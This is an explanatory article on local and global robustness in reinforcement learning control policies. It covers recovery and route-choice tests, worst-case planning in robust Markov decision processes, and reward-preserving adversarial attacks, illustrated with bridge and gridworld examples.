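# Local and global robustness in learned control policies: recovering from disturbances and avoiding risky routes

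## Recovering from disturbances and choosing safer routes: two abilities and their tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more numerical reward over time. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, cars and power grids, usually by training them in a simulator, which only imitates the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how controllers that do well in simulation can lose performance when friction, sensor noise or other conditions change. Robustness means continuing to perform well under such changes. It includes at least two abilities, and a controller can have one without the other.

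*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) uses the example of a narrow bridge to distinguish recovering from disturbances from choosing safer routes. An agent, the program that chooses actions, has to reach a goal, and a bridge lies on the way. On open ground, most nearby positions lead to much the same future, so the agent can still find its way even when a disturbance wipes out nearly everything it observes or pushes it hard. On the bridge, a disturbance that strong makes crossing virtually impossible, even after unlimited training. A robust agent should take another path if one exists and is only slightly worse. If the bridge is the only way, the agent has to cross and must be able to recover there, which also requires disturbances weak enough to make recovery possible.

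Schott and colleagues define local robustness as "the ability to recover from perturbations while maintaining long-term performance" and global robustness as "the ability to favor safer over excessively risky trajectories without invalidating the task". A trajectory, or route, is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Both definitions require the agent to keep performing its task. An agent that stops in front of the bridge and stays there avoids falling but never arrives, so its policy is over-conservative and has neither ability in any useful sense. The definition of global robustness doesn't specify how much risk is excessive, so anyone who tests for it has to decide that separately.

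The two abilities overlap somewhat. An agent that keeps to the middle of the bridge to stay away from its edge is avoiding danger, but Schott and colleagues count this as local robustness because the route stays the same. Keeping a distance from danger can also make recovery easier. In *Viability of Future Actions*, a 2025 paper on training with a bonus for varied behaviour, policies that stayed farther from forbidden regions were generally also more robust to noise in their actions.

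### States, actions and values

At each step the environment is in some state *s*, for instance the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, written π, is the learned rule that picks the action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

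return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away contributes about 37 percent of its value to the return. Nominal performance is the return a policy achieves when nothing disturbs it.

Two functions express how good a situation is for an agent. V(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* onward under a given policy. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy after that. At the fork in the road, the Q-value of heading for the bridge minus the Q-value of heading for the detour is the expected return the agent gives up by choosing the detour. Global robustness depends largely on how the threat of disturbance changes that difference. Local robustness depends on V in the states where a push leaves the agent. If V is still high there, the agent can recover.

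### Adversaries and adversarial training

An adversary is an opponent, often itself a trained policy, that chooses disturbances to harm the agent. It can attack in two main ways. An observation attack falsifies the information the agent acts on, such as sensor readings, while leaving the world unchanged. A dynamics attack changes how the world responds, for example through a push or altered friction. In their survey, Schott and colleagues point out that a false reading affects the rest of a run only if it changes what the agent does at that step. A push moves the robot whatever the agent decides, and the run continues from its new position. Recovery is therefore somewhat different in the two cases, because after a push the agent may know exactly how bad its position is, whereas under an observation attack it may not know that its position is fine.

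Adversarial training exposes the agent to an adversary while it learns. In its standard form it is a max-min problem:

max over π of [ min over ξ in B of the expected return of π under ξ ]

Here ξ is the adversary and B is the uncertainty set, which contains all the disturbances the adversary may choose from. The size of a single disturbance is its attack magnitude, η, and B usually sets an upper limit on it. The inner part of the formula finds the disturbance that hurts each policy most, and the outer part chooses the policy whose worst result is best. That result is the worst-case value. Worst-case planning computes it directly, which is possible for small problems with known rules. With neural networks, the agent and the adversary usually train side by side, and the solution is approximate.

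A small B allows only weak attacks, which teach the agent little, while a large B allows attacks strong enough to deprive the agent of the reward it needs to learn or make the task unsolvable for any policy. According to the survey, training with an extremely large B leads to a policy that gives every action the same probability. In 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed reward-preserving attacks as a remedy. These limit the adversary so that the agent can always obtain some of the return.

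The max-min formula does not distinguish between the two abilities, because a policy can raise its worst-case value either by learning to regain its balance on the bridge or by avoiding the bridge.

### Other meanings of "local" and "global"

Both words have other established uses that are easy to confuse with these. In neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of a network mathematically, "local" means near one input. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a classifier locally robust at a reference input if every input within a distance ε of it receives the same label. Their global robustness requires that the outputs for any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, differ by at most δ. This guarantees smooth behaviour, but a controller could satisfy it and still take the bridge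 every time. In adversarial training, the words can also describe the adversary's timing. A local adversary picks a new disturbance at each step, while a global one sets something like the friction of the floor once per episode (one run). Schott and colleagues also use this sense, in an appendix to the paper that defines the two abilities.

### A test for recovery

To test recovery, a tester puts the agent in a chosen state, applies a disturbance of known magnitude at a chosen moment, and then does not intervene again. The main result is whether the agent still completes the task. The tester also counts the steps until the agent gets back on course, and compares the return from that moment on with the return of an undisturbed run from the same state.

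The tester has to choose the starting state when testing recovery. A policy that avoids the bridge never has to withstand a push there, so its lack of falls is no evidence of good balance. To test its balance, the tester has to start it in the middle of the bridge. The disturbance also has to end, because otherwise the test would measure both recovery and the ability to keep working under constant interference.

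Research on teams of cooperating agents makes almost the same distinction, between robustness and resilience. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the expected return while a disturbance acts, and resilience as the expected return of a run that begins in a disturbed state and continues with no further disturbance. Its example is a city's power grid, which should keep working through voltage fluctuations (robustness) and resume operation after an earthquake blacks it out (resilience).

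The distinction matters in practice because Li and colleagues found policies with only one of the two properties. Some recovered well from many disturbed starting states but failed under persistent forces or sensor noise. Others worked reliably under continuous noise but failed when they started from an unusual state, often because they had met few such states in training. In 82,620 experiments with 13 types of disturbance, the correlation between robustness and resilience was small when disturbances were large. Success against one type of disturbance also did not carry over to the rest. For example, policies that could handle noisy actions might still fail with noisy observations. A good result in a recovery test is therefore evidence mainly about the type of disturbance tested.

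Local robustness is broader than resilience. It includes filtering out false readings during an attack, which Li and colleagues would class as robustness rather than resilience. The recovery test measures only the part that corresponds to resilience. It also measures how fast the agent recovers, because the total return over a long run can hide a slow recovery.

### A test for route choice

The route test gives the agent a short, dangerous route to the goal and a longer, safe one, and records which it takes. The test does not require an attack, because a policy that has learned to avoid a danger will usually avoid it even without a disturbance. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on risk-averse learning, includes a test of this kind. Its agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step, 35 for reaching the goal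 and −35 for entering a danger cell. Noise can divert the agent's moves, but the paper reports the path it follows without noise.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a slippery cliff walk. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 30. The chance of slipping is 2 percent in the row beside the cliff, 80 percent in the middle row and zero in the top row, so the top row is the safe route. An ordinary learner, which maximises expected return, favoured the short route along the edge. Two learners set to be highly risk-averse favoured routes farther from the edge.

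*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) includes a driving task in which a safe detour has only a slightly lower expected return than a risky shortcut. The shortcut takes 91 steps and passes through twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2 percent chance of a crash, so about 13.5 percent of drives on it end in a crash. The shortest safe detour takes 136 steps. The agent loses 1 point per step and 40 for a crash, and earns 300 for arriving. The expected return is 169.4 for the shortcut and 164 for the detour, a difference of about 3 percent.

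Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that planned their routes from recorded data. The one that maximised expected return took the shortcut however much data it had. A risk-averse agent, which gave priority to the worst outcomes, also took the shortcut with 67 or fewer observations of each hazard cell, and became reliably safe only at 167. With too few recorded crashes, it estimated the risk as too low to justify the detour. The third agent, which was risk-averse and also allowed for errors in its own estimates, chose the detour from the first observation on. A policy can therefore fail a route test because it gives bad outcomes too little weight or because it has never learned that they happen.

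A harder problem with the test is that the risky route may really be better on average, as it was by a small margin in the driving task. *TAP* (2026) describes the same situation for language-model agents: when the dangerous condition is rare, the shortcut earns a higher mean reward than the careful path, though its worst outcomes are far worse. A policy trained to maximise average return is correct by that standard when it takes such a shortcut. Calling the route excessively risky requires a judgement beyond average return, and a route test is only informative if the tester states the chance of an accident and how much return is lost by avoiding it.

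### Four policies with the same score

Most studies of robustness report a policy's average return under attack, but this figure cannot replace the two tests. Suppose any policy earns 90 points by taking the detour, and the adversary can do harm only on the bridge, where it pushes the agent in one crossing out of ten. A fast crosser with poor balance earns 100 points if it isn't pushed and 0 if it is. A slow crosser with good balance earns 91 points normally and 81 after a push. Both crossers average 90 points, the same as the detour, so the average shows neither how well a policy recovers from a push nor which route it takes.

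| Policy | Route test | Recovery test on the bridge | Undisturbed return | Average return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour, good balance | Pass | Pass | 90 | 90 |
| Takes the detour, poor balance | Pass | Fail | 90 | 90 |
| Crosses slowly, good balance | Fail | Pass | 91 | 90 |
| Crosses fast, poor balance | Fail | Fail | 100 | 90 |

All four policies average 90. If the adversary pushed more often, in every second crossing, the fast crosser's average would drop to 50 and the slow crosser's to 86. The two policies that take the detour would still average 90 however often the adversary pushed, because they are never on the bridge. The difference between those two appears only when someone closes the detour, which may be too late to discover it.

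Whether the slow crosser should fail the route test is debatable. It never falls, so the bridge may not be excessively risky for this policy. A route's danger depends partly on how well the agent recovers, so a tester comparing policies has to either set one standard of risk for all of them or measure the risk separately for each.

Some tasks offer no choice of route. Schott and colleagues used such a task in their neural-network experiments, reporting the return per episode of a simulated runner under observation attacks. These results give indirect evidence about local robustness, but they cannot show whether a policy would have taken a safer route around the bridge.

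## A gridworld with a dangerous shortcut: planning for the worst case

Improving an agent's ability to recover can change which route it chooses. A small illustration with made-up numbers shows how. An agent stands at a fork. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 points, the detour is worth 8, and a fall from the bridge is worth 0. A gust of wind comes on 30 percent of crossings, and the agent then regains its balance with probability *r*. It falls only if the gust comes and recovery fails, so the expected return of the bridge is

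10 × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − *r*)) = 7 + 3*r*

The bridge beats the detour once *r* exceeds 1/3. An agent that maximises expected return therefore behaves as follows:

| Chance of recovery, *r* | Value of the bridge | Route taken | Runs that end in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | Detour | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | Detour | 0% |
| 0.4 | 8.2 | Bridge | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | Bridge | 15% |
| 0.8 | 9.4 | Bridge | 6% |
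| 1 | 10.0 | Bridge | 0% |

While its balance is poor, the agent stays off the bridge and never falls. Just past *r* = 1/3 it starts to cross, and almost one run in five ends in a fall. Better recovery can therefore make an agent take more risk. If an engineer trained this agent to withstand gusts, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.5, falls would go from none to 15 percent of runs. The average return, which the agent maximises, would still rise from 8 to 8.5. If the engineer wants fewer falls, the agent has to maximise something else. One option is worst-case planning, which researchers have studied since the 1970s.

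### Value iteration with an adversary

A Markov decision process is the formal name for a set of states and actions together with their transition probabilities and rewards. A planner that knows all of these can compute the best policy without any trial and error, using a method called value iteration. It keeps a table with one entry Q(*s*, *a*) for every state and action, fills it with zeros, and then improves every entry again and again with the Bellman update:

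Q(*s*, *a*) ← sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [reward + γ × max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The bracket contains the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

In practice, people estimate P from limited data or build it into a simulator, and it may be wrong. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single P with an uncertainty set of possible ones, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) calls such a planner "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning that it is cautious only about uncertain probabilities. If gusts are known to come on exactly 30 percent of crossings, it treats that risk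 as an ordinary planner would and crosses at *r* = 0.5.

Robust value iteration changes one step of the ordinary method:

1. Set every Q(*s*, *a*) to zero.
2. For each state and action, work out what every possible next state is worth: the reward for getting there plus γ times the best Q-value available there.
3. Among the transition probabilities that the uncertainty set allows for this state and action, find those that make the expected worth lowest. This minimum is the new Q(*s*, *a*).
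4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the whole table until the entries stop changing. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A corridor leading to a goal shows how the minimum works. The goal is worth 1, and every step towards it passes a deadly cell worth −1. In the nominal model, which ignores uncertainty, each step succeeds. The adversary may divert up to a quarter of the probability into the deadly cell. Ignoring discounting, the last step before the goal is then worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The step before it leads to a cell worth 0.5, so it is worth 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125. One step earlier, the value is 0.75 × 0.125 − 0.25, or about −0.16, so an agent three steps from the goal would choose any action worth 0 over continuing.

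The method converges because each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Suppose two tables differ by at most *d* in any entry. The best available Q-values in the next state then also differ by at most *d*, and so do their averages under any fixed transition probabilities. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γ*d*. Taking the minimum over the uncertainty set cannot increase it, because if every number in a collection changes by at most γ*d*, so does the minimum. The update is therefore a contraction. It leaves exactly one table unchanged, and after *k* rounds the error is at most γ^*k* times the initial error. At γ = 0.999, this guarantees only that the error halves every 693 rounds, although a small problem may converge much sooner.

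### Why the adversary may choose separately everywhere

Step 3 takes a separate minimum for every state-action pair. This gives the true worst case only if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities independently for each pair, a condition called sa-rectangularity (*s* for state, *a* for action). Under this condition, the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities, as Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*.

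The name "rectangular" comes from geometry. Let *p* and *q*, each between 0 and 1, be the chances of a gust on two stretches of path. If the adversary can set them independently, the possible pairs fill a square. If both stretches always have the same weather, *p* equals *q* and the pairs lie on the square's diagonal. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give a formal version of this example, in which the smallest rectangular set that contains the diagonal is the whole square.

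Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the adversary's choice in one state never rules out its choice in another, so the separate minima always fit together into one model in the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that for a fixed policy the adversary's problem is then also an ordinary Markov decision process, with the allowed transition probabilities as its actions. There is also always a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. The plan therefore covers states that the agent would reach only after a push, as local robustness requires.

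The drawback is that the planner is too cautious. The square contains many combinations of weather that never occur, and the planner guards against all of them. The adversary can also act at every step, as in the corridor, where three moderate disturbances in a row made the goal not worth reaching. Schott and colleagues note that sa-rectangular sets usually allow attacks strong enough to make the task too hard or even impossible, and that the resulting policies are too conservative.

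### The bridge under worst-case planning

Now suppose that the wind at the fork blows from either the west or the east for the whole run, and the planner has no information about which is more likely. A west wind always knocks the agent off the bridge, so crossing is worth 0, while the detour is still worth 8. In an east wind, the bridge is still worth 10, but the agent moves more slowly on the detour, which is then worth 6. The worst-case values are 0 for the bridge and 6 for the detour, so the planner chooses the detour. This choice is an example of global robustness because the agent gives up the chance of 10 points for a route that avoids the fall and still gets it to the goal.

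A stronger adversary can make the planner stay put. This happens if the adversary can reduce the value of both routes to −1, for instance by pushing the agent into a deadly cell on either one, while staying put is worth 0. The resulting policy has the best worst-case value, but it is over-conservative. If a penalty made staying put worth −2, the agent would set off, but it would have no reason to prefer the safer route because both would still be worth −1 in the worst case.

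The size of the uncertainty set therefore determines how much risk counts as excessive. In the gust example, with *r* = 0.5 and a detour that is always worth 8, suppose the adversary can choose any gust probability up to a limit *g*. The worst-case value of the bridge is then 10 − 5*g*, so the planner crosses if *g* is below 40 percent and takes the detour if it is above. The algorithm does not set *g*, so someone has to choose it.

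### The published gridworld

Schott and colleagues tested both kinds of planning on a gridworld, a map of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal, worth +1, is in the top-left corner. Black cells end the run with a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.999, so taking 20 extra steps reduces the goal's value by only about 2 percent. In the nominal model every move succeeds, so an ordinary planner assigns no penalty to a path that runs beside black cells.

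The attacks are dynamics attacks, which change where a move leads. The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball, which limits how much probability the adversary can shift and how far. In the version used here, shifting a fraction *m* of the probability over a distance *d* counts as *m* × *d*², and the total may not exceed the square of the attack magnitude η. With η equal to half a cell, for example, the adversary could send the agent one cell off course a quarter of the time, as in the corridor, or two cells off course about 6 percent of the time. Nearby dangers therefore matter much more than distant ones, which is realistic for pushes.

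The exact worst case in this ball may not be unique, and a planner that jumps between equally bad distributions becomes unstable. Schott and colleagues therefore solved a smoother problem. Instead of facing a strict limit, the adversary is penalized by 1/η per unit of squared distance, and an extra term spreads the probability smoothly over the possible next cells. They solved this with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adjusts two lists of multipliers in turn. One keeps the starting distribution equal to the nominal one, and the other shifts the result towards low-value cells. Without a strict limit, the attack can be somewhat weaker or stronger than intended for a given η.

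Ordinary value iteration took the path with the best nominal return. Robust value iteration avoided the path to the goal altogether, like the agent that stays put at the bridge, so it missed the entire reward of +1 even without any disturbance. The corridor may explain this caution. An attempt that ends at the goal with probability *p* and in a black cell otherwise is worth about 2*p* − 1, which is negative when the worst-case chance of reaching the goal is below one half. An agent that stays away from both the goal and the black cells gets 0.

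This result about route choice comes from one map, with an uncertainty set that Schott and colleagues describe as rather large. It shows that worst-case planning can make an agent give up a solvable task, but gives little evidence of how often that happens. On the same map, a planner with a more limited adversary reached the goal.

Worst-case planning can also produce the intended behaviour. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) includes a cliff walk in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and a fall brings a penalty and sends it back to the start. The best policy for the nominal model follows the edge despite a small chance of falling, while the best policy for the worst model tends to keep away from the edge but still heads for the goal. The rewards probably explain part of the difference from the gridworld, since giving up is a poor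 choice even in the worst case when time matters and a fall doesn't end the run.

In the cliff walk, an agent also learned such a policy without being given the worst model. The method in the 2023 paper estimates that model from samples of the nominal model and trains an ordinary learning algorithm on it. The learned policy closely resembled the exact solution.

### Weaker forms of rectangularity

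The most direct way to reduce excessive caution is to forbid combinations that can't occur. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses independently for each state, but it must choose jointly for all the actions in that state, before it knows which one the agent will take. Ho and colleagues study sets in which the adversary has a fixed budget per state, so making the bridge worse leaves less of the budget for making the detour worse.

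At the windy fork, the adversary must therefore choose one wind for both routes, so the agent can do better by choosing its route at random. If it crosses the bridge with probability *x*, its expected return is 8(1 − *x*) in a west wind and 6 + 4*x* in an east wind. The two are equal at *x* = 1/6, which raises the worst-case expected return from 6 to about 6.67. But in a west wind, one run in six now ends in a fall, so a tester who wants no falls would prefer the sa-rectangular plan.

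Goyal and Grand-Clement proposed another form, r-rectangularity. It assumes that a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, and lets the adversary choose each factor independently. One factor can affect many states at once, which s-rectangularity doesn't allow. In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case and nominal returns than policies planned with s-rectangular sets.

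An adversary with even less freedom would have to pick one model for the whole run and preserve any real-world links between states. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, argue that such links are common. For example, when people estimate all transition probabilities from the same data, an error in one limits the plausible errors in the others. In healthcare, a patient's genetic background may influence many transitions at once. The best policy may then need memory. If the wind at the fork also blows on the path leading up to it, an agent that remembers the wind's direction can cross in an east wind and take the detour in a west wind. This guarantees it at least 8, compared with 6 under sa-rectangularity.

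### What the weaker forms cost to compute

For sa-rectangular sets, several papers in 2026 showed that exact planning is efficient if the discount factor is fixed. The strongest results are strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved this for sets that limit the error in each probability separately. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues added sets that limit the sum of the errors. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended the result to Wasserstein balls, the kind of set used in the gridworld. Problems like the gridworld can therefore be solved exactly and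 efficiently, so the Sinkhorn approximation is convenient but not required.

Even under sa-rectangularity, the shape of the set affects how hard the worst-case value is to compute. If the set limits the straight-line distance between probability distributions, deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that comparison, a problem open since 1976. The discount factor matters too, because the upper bound that Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues give for the number of rounds of policy improvement contains the factor log(1 − γ)/log γ. This factor is about 22 at γ = 0.9 and about 6,900 at the gridworld's 0.999, though actual running times may be far lower than the bound suggests.

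For s-rectangular sets, exact solutions are harder to find and to write down. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2 in which the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1 (about 73 percent), which is irrational even though the problem can be described entirely with whole numbers. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) studied whether any policy can guarantee a given return. For sa-rectangular sets with flat sides, they placed this problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For s-rectangular sets, they could place it only in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and may include much harder problems.

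Approximate solutions are usually enough, and s-rectangularity can add little computation when finding them. Ho and colleagues reduced the Bellman update for a broad class of s-rectangular sets to a few simple geometric problems. Their algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and were often only a logarithmic factor slower than planning without an adversary. The less conservative s-rectangular model is therefore practical for many problems small enough for tabular planning.

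Without any rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which only one state gives a reward and the adversary tries to delay the agent's return to it. The longest possible delay comes from a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem.

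Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, proved that finding a nearly optimal policy can also be NP-hard, even if the set contains only a finite number of models. They also refuted earlier claims that gradient descent, which improves a policy in small steps, always finds a nearly optimal one. In their counterexample, the set has two models. A policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is better than all its neighbours, so gradient descent with small steps stays close to it, although another policy has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. They showed that gradient descent succeeds for sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets if every state has some chance of being the starting state. The question is still open for s-rectangular sets.

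## Limiting the adversary: when a policy switches to the safer route

Worst-case planning uses uncertainty sets to limit the size of a disturbance, but the same push does far more harm on the bridge than on open ground. Schott and colleagues therefore limit the harm directly. In their reward-preserving attacks, the adversary may use any disturbance in the uncertainty set that still lets the agent obtain a fixed fraction, α, of the value at stake.

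### A limit on lost value

For each state *s* and action *a*, let Q_nom(*s*, *a*) be the best value the agent can obtain when nothing disturbs it, and Q_worst(*s*, *a*) the best it can obtain against an unrestricted adversary. Ordinary value iteration computes the first number and robust value iteration the second. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving at *s* and *a* if

Q_ξ(*s*, *a*) ≥ Q_worst(*s*, *a*) + α × [Q_nom(*s*, *a*) − Q_worst(*s*, *a*)]

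It is α-reward-preserving for the whole environment if this holds for every state and action. At α = 0 the adversary can do anything the uncertainty set permits, and at α = 1 it cannot lower any value. If crossing the bridge has a value of 10 in calm weather and 0 in the worst case, then at α = 0.6 the adversary must leave the crossing with a value of at least 6.

Q_ξ is the value for a policy that has fully adapted to the attack, so the current agent may still lose everything to a permitted attack. The definition guarantees only that some policy would do better, which gives the agent something to learn.

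A simpler approach would be to mix the two environments, with each step following the nominal rules with probability α and the worst-case rules otherwise. Schott and colleagues point out that mixing does not guarantee any fixed share of the value. Suppose the bridge takes ten steps to cross, and the worst-case adversary can push the agent off at any of them. In a mixture with α = 0.6, the agent survives each step with probability 0.6 and the whole crossing with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so the crossing is worth about 0.06 instead of 10. Under a reward-preserving attack it is worth at least 6, so the agent falls in at most 40 percent of crossings. The adversary could spread this risk evenly, at about 5 percent per step, or concentrate it in one step.

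The right-hand side of the inequality equals (1 − α) × Q_worst + α × Q_nom, a value interpolated between the worst case and the nominal case. These interpolated values generally do not belong to any real environment, although it would be convenient to compute them for every state and action and let the agent act on them. At the windy fork from worst-case planning, the worst-case values were 0 for the bridge and 6 for the detour. If the nominal values, in calm weather, are 10 and 8, and α = 0.6, then the interpolated values are 6 for the bridge and 7.2 for the detour.

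Suppose one safe step, with no reward and no discounting, leads to the fork. Its nominal value is 10, because the agent can then cross the bridge, and its worst-case value is 6, because the agent can take the detour. The interpolated value of the step is therefore 8.4. But the step leads only to the fork, so it can't be worth more than the better of the two routes, which has an interpolated value of 7.2. An attack that respects the limit on the step has to leave one of the routes worth at least 8.4. The interpolated value is therefore a lower bound that an attack may be unable to reach everywhere at once.

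### When the adversary can destroy everything

In one special case, the interpolated values do fit together. Suppose the uncertainty set is so large that the worst-case value is the same minimum, R_min, for every state and action. The interpolated value, written Q̂, is then

Q̂(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × R_min + α × Q_nom(*s*, *a*)

For any α above 0, a higher nominal value means a higher Q̂, so the actions keep their nominal ranking. Schott and colleagues call this result reward structure preservation (Property 1). To prove it, they solve the formula for Q_nom and substitute that into the Bellman equation, which gives

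Q̂(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [α × reward + (1 − α)(1 − γ) × R_min + γ × max over *a′* of Q̂(*s′*, *a′*)]

This is the Bellman equation of the undisturbed environment with every reward multiplied by α and shifted by a constant. Grand-Clément notes that such a change does not affect which policies are optimal, provided α is positive.

The rescaled rewards are a mathematical device, so the adversary still needs an attack that produces these values. Such an attack is easy to find if R_min is 0 and the task's only reward is at the goal. The adversary lets the last step to the goal succeed with probability α, otherwise sends the agent to a dead end with no reward, and changes nothing else. Every value then falls to α times its nominal value. The bridge is worth 10α and the detour 8α, so the agent never switches to the detour, whatever α is. Schott and colleagues similarly conclude that attacks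 that preserve the whole reward structure give the agent no reason to prefer a wider, and therefore safer, bridge.

They expect the agent to learn local robustness from the same attacks, because a way to recover always exists. Under observation attacks, the agent could learn to filter out noise, and under dynamics attacks, it could learn to stay away from the edge of the bridge. This is plausible, but Property 1 does not prove it. If the middle and the edge of the bridge have the same nominal value, they also have the same Q̂, so the formula does not favor the middle. Also, an adversary that does all its harm at the goal never pushes the agent on the bridge. Property 1 shows that the agent can train against very strong attacks without being drawn away from its nominal route. How much it learns about recovery depends on where the attacks occur during training.

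### The switching threshold

With a smaller uncertainty set, the worst case can be much worse on one route than on another, and the agent may change its mind. Two differences determine whether it does:

- the nominal loss, *L*, is the nominal value of the bridge minus that of the detour;
- the worst-case gain, *G*, is the worst-case value of the detour minus that of the bridge.

If the attack brings both routes down to their interpolated values, the detour is better by (1 − α) × *G* − α × *L*. The agent therefore switches when

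*G* > α/(1 − α) × *L*

This is the main part of Property 2. The factor α/(1 − α) is the number of points the agent must gain in the worst case for each point it gives up in the nominal case. At α = 0.5 the factor is 1, so both cases count equally. At the windy fork, *L* is 2 and *G* is 6, so the agent takes the detour when the factor is below 3, that is, when α is below 0.75.

| α | Exchange rate | Value of the bridge | Value of the detour | Route taken |
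|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Detour |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 3 | 6.6 | Detour |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.2 | Detour |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 7.8 | Bridge |

The result changes with the stronger adversary that reduces the value of both routes to −1. A worst-case planner then stays put, which is worth 0 with or without an attack. *G* is then 0, and the bridge is worth more than the detour at every α above 0. With α = 0.3, the bridge is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 10 = 2.3 and the detour 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 8 = 1.7, so the agent resumes its task by the risky route, as it does for any α above 1/11. Limiting the adversary has made the agent less conservative but hasn't given it global robustness.

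### The correction and its sign

Because the interpolated value is only a lower bound, the exact condition needs a correction. Let ε be the amount by which a route's actual value under the attack exceeds its interpolated value. The detour is better if its interpolated value plus ε_detour exceeds the bridge's interpolated value plus ε_bridge. Rearranging gives

*G* > α/(1 − α) × *L* − δ, where δ = (ε_detour − ε_bridge)/(1 − α)

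Schott and colleagues state Property 2 with +δ, but this appears to be a mistake. The second-to-last line of their proof has −(1 − α)δ on the right-hand side, and dividing by 1 − α gives −δ. The minus sign also makes sense, since an attack that spares the detour should make switching to it easier.

The fork with a safe step before it confirms that the sign should be minus. At α = 0.6, the safe step must still be worth at least 8.4 under attack. If no attack can raise the detour above its nominal value of 8, the bridge must be worth at least 8.4. Suppose the attack makes the bridge worth exactly 8.4 and the detour worth its minimum of 7.2. Then ε_bridge is 2.4, ε_detour is 0 and δ is −6. With the minus sign, *G* would have to exceed 3 + 6 = 9 for the agent to switch to the detour. Since *G* is only 6, the formula correctly predicts that the agent stays with the bridge. With the plus sign,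 *G* would only have to exceed −3, so the formula would wrongly predict the detour.

The correction reverses the agent's choice in this example. The threshold of 0.75 is exact if the run starts at the fork and each route is a single gamble. With the extra step, the adversary must leave at least one route worth 6 + 4α or more. When α is above 0.5, the detour cannot be worth that much, so the agent takes the bridge.

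Schott and colleagues show that δ shrinks towards zero as the uncertainty set gets smaller. This is only limited reassurance, because in a very small set the attacks barely change any values, so the agent doesn't switch to the safer route. A set large enough to reverse the agent's preference may also be large enough to make δ matter. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that values can be especially sensitive in dangerous zones.

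### Limiting whole environments instead

An older approach applies a limit to the environment as a whole. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call an environment feasible if some policy could achieve a return of at least λ in it, and heavily penalise the adversary for choosing any other. In their example, a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which. One cabinet is locked, and a failed attempt carries a penalty. An unrestricted adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet so often that the robot may do better not to try. With λ = 1, placing the bowl there is infeasible, and the best policy is always to look for it. In a gridworld and three simulated control tasks, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns in feasible environments than agents trained with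 three alternative objectives, including the ordinary max-min one.

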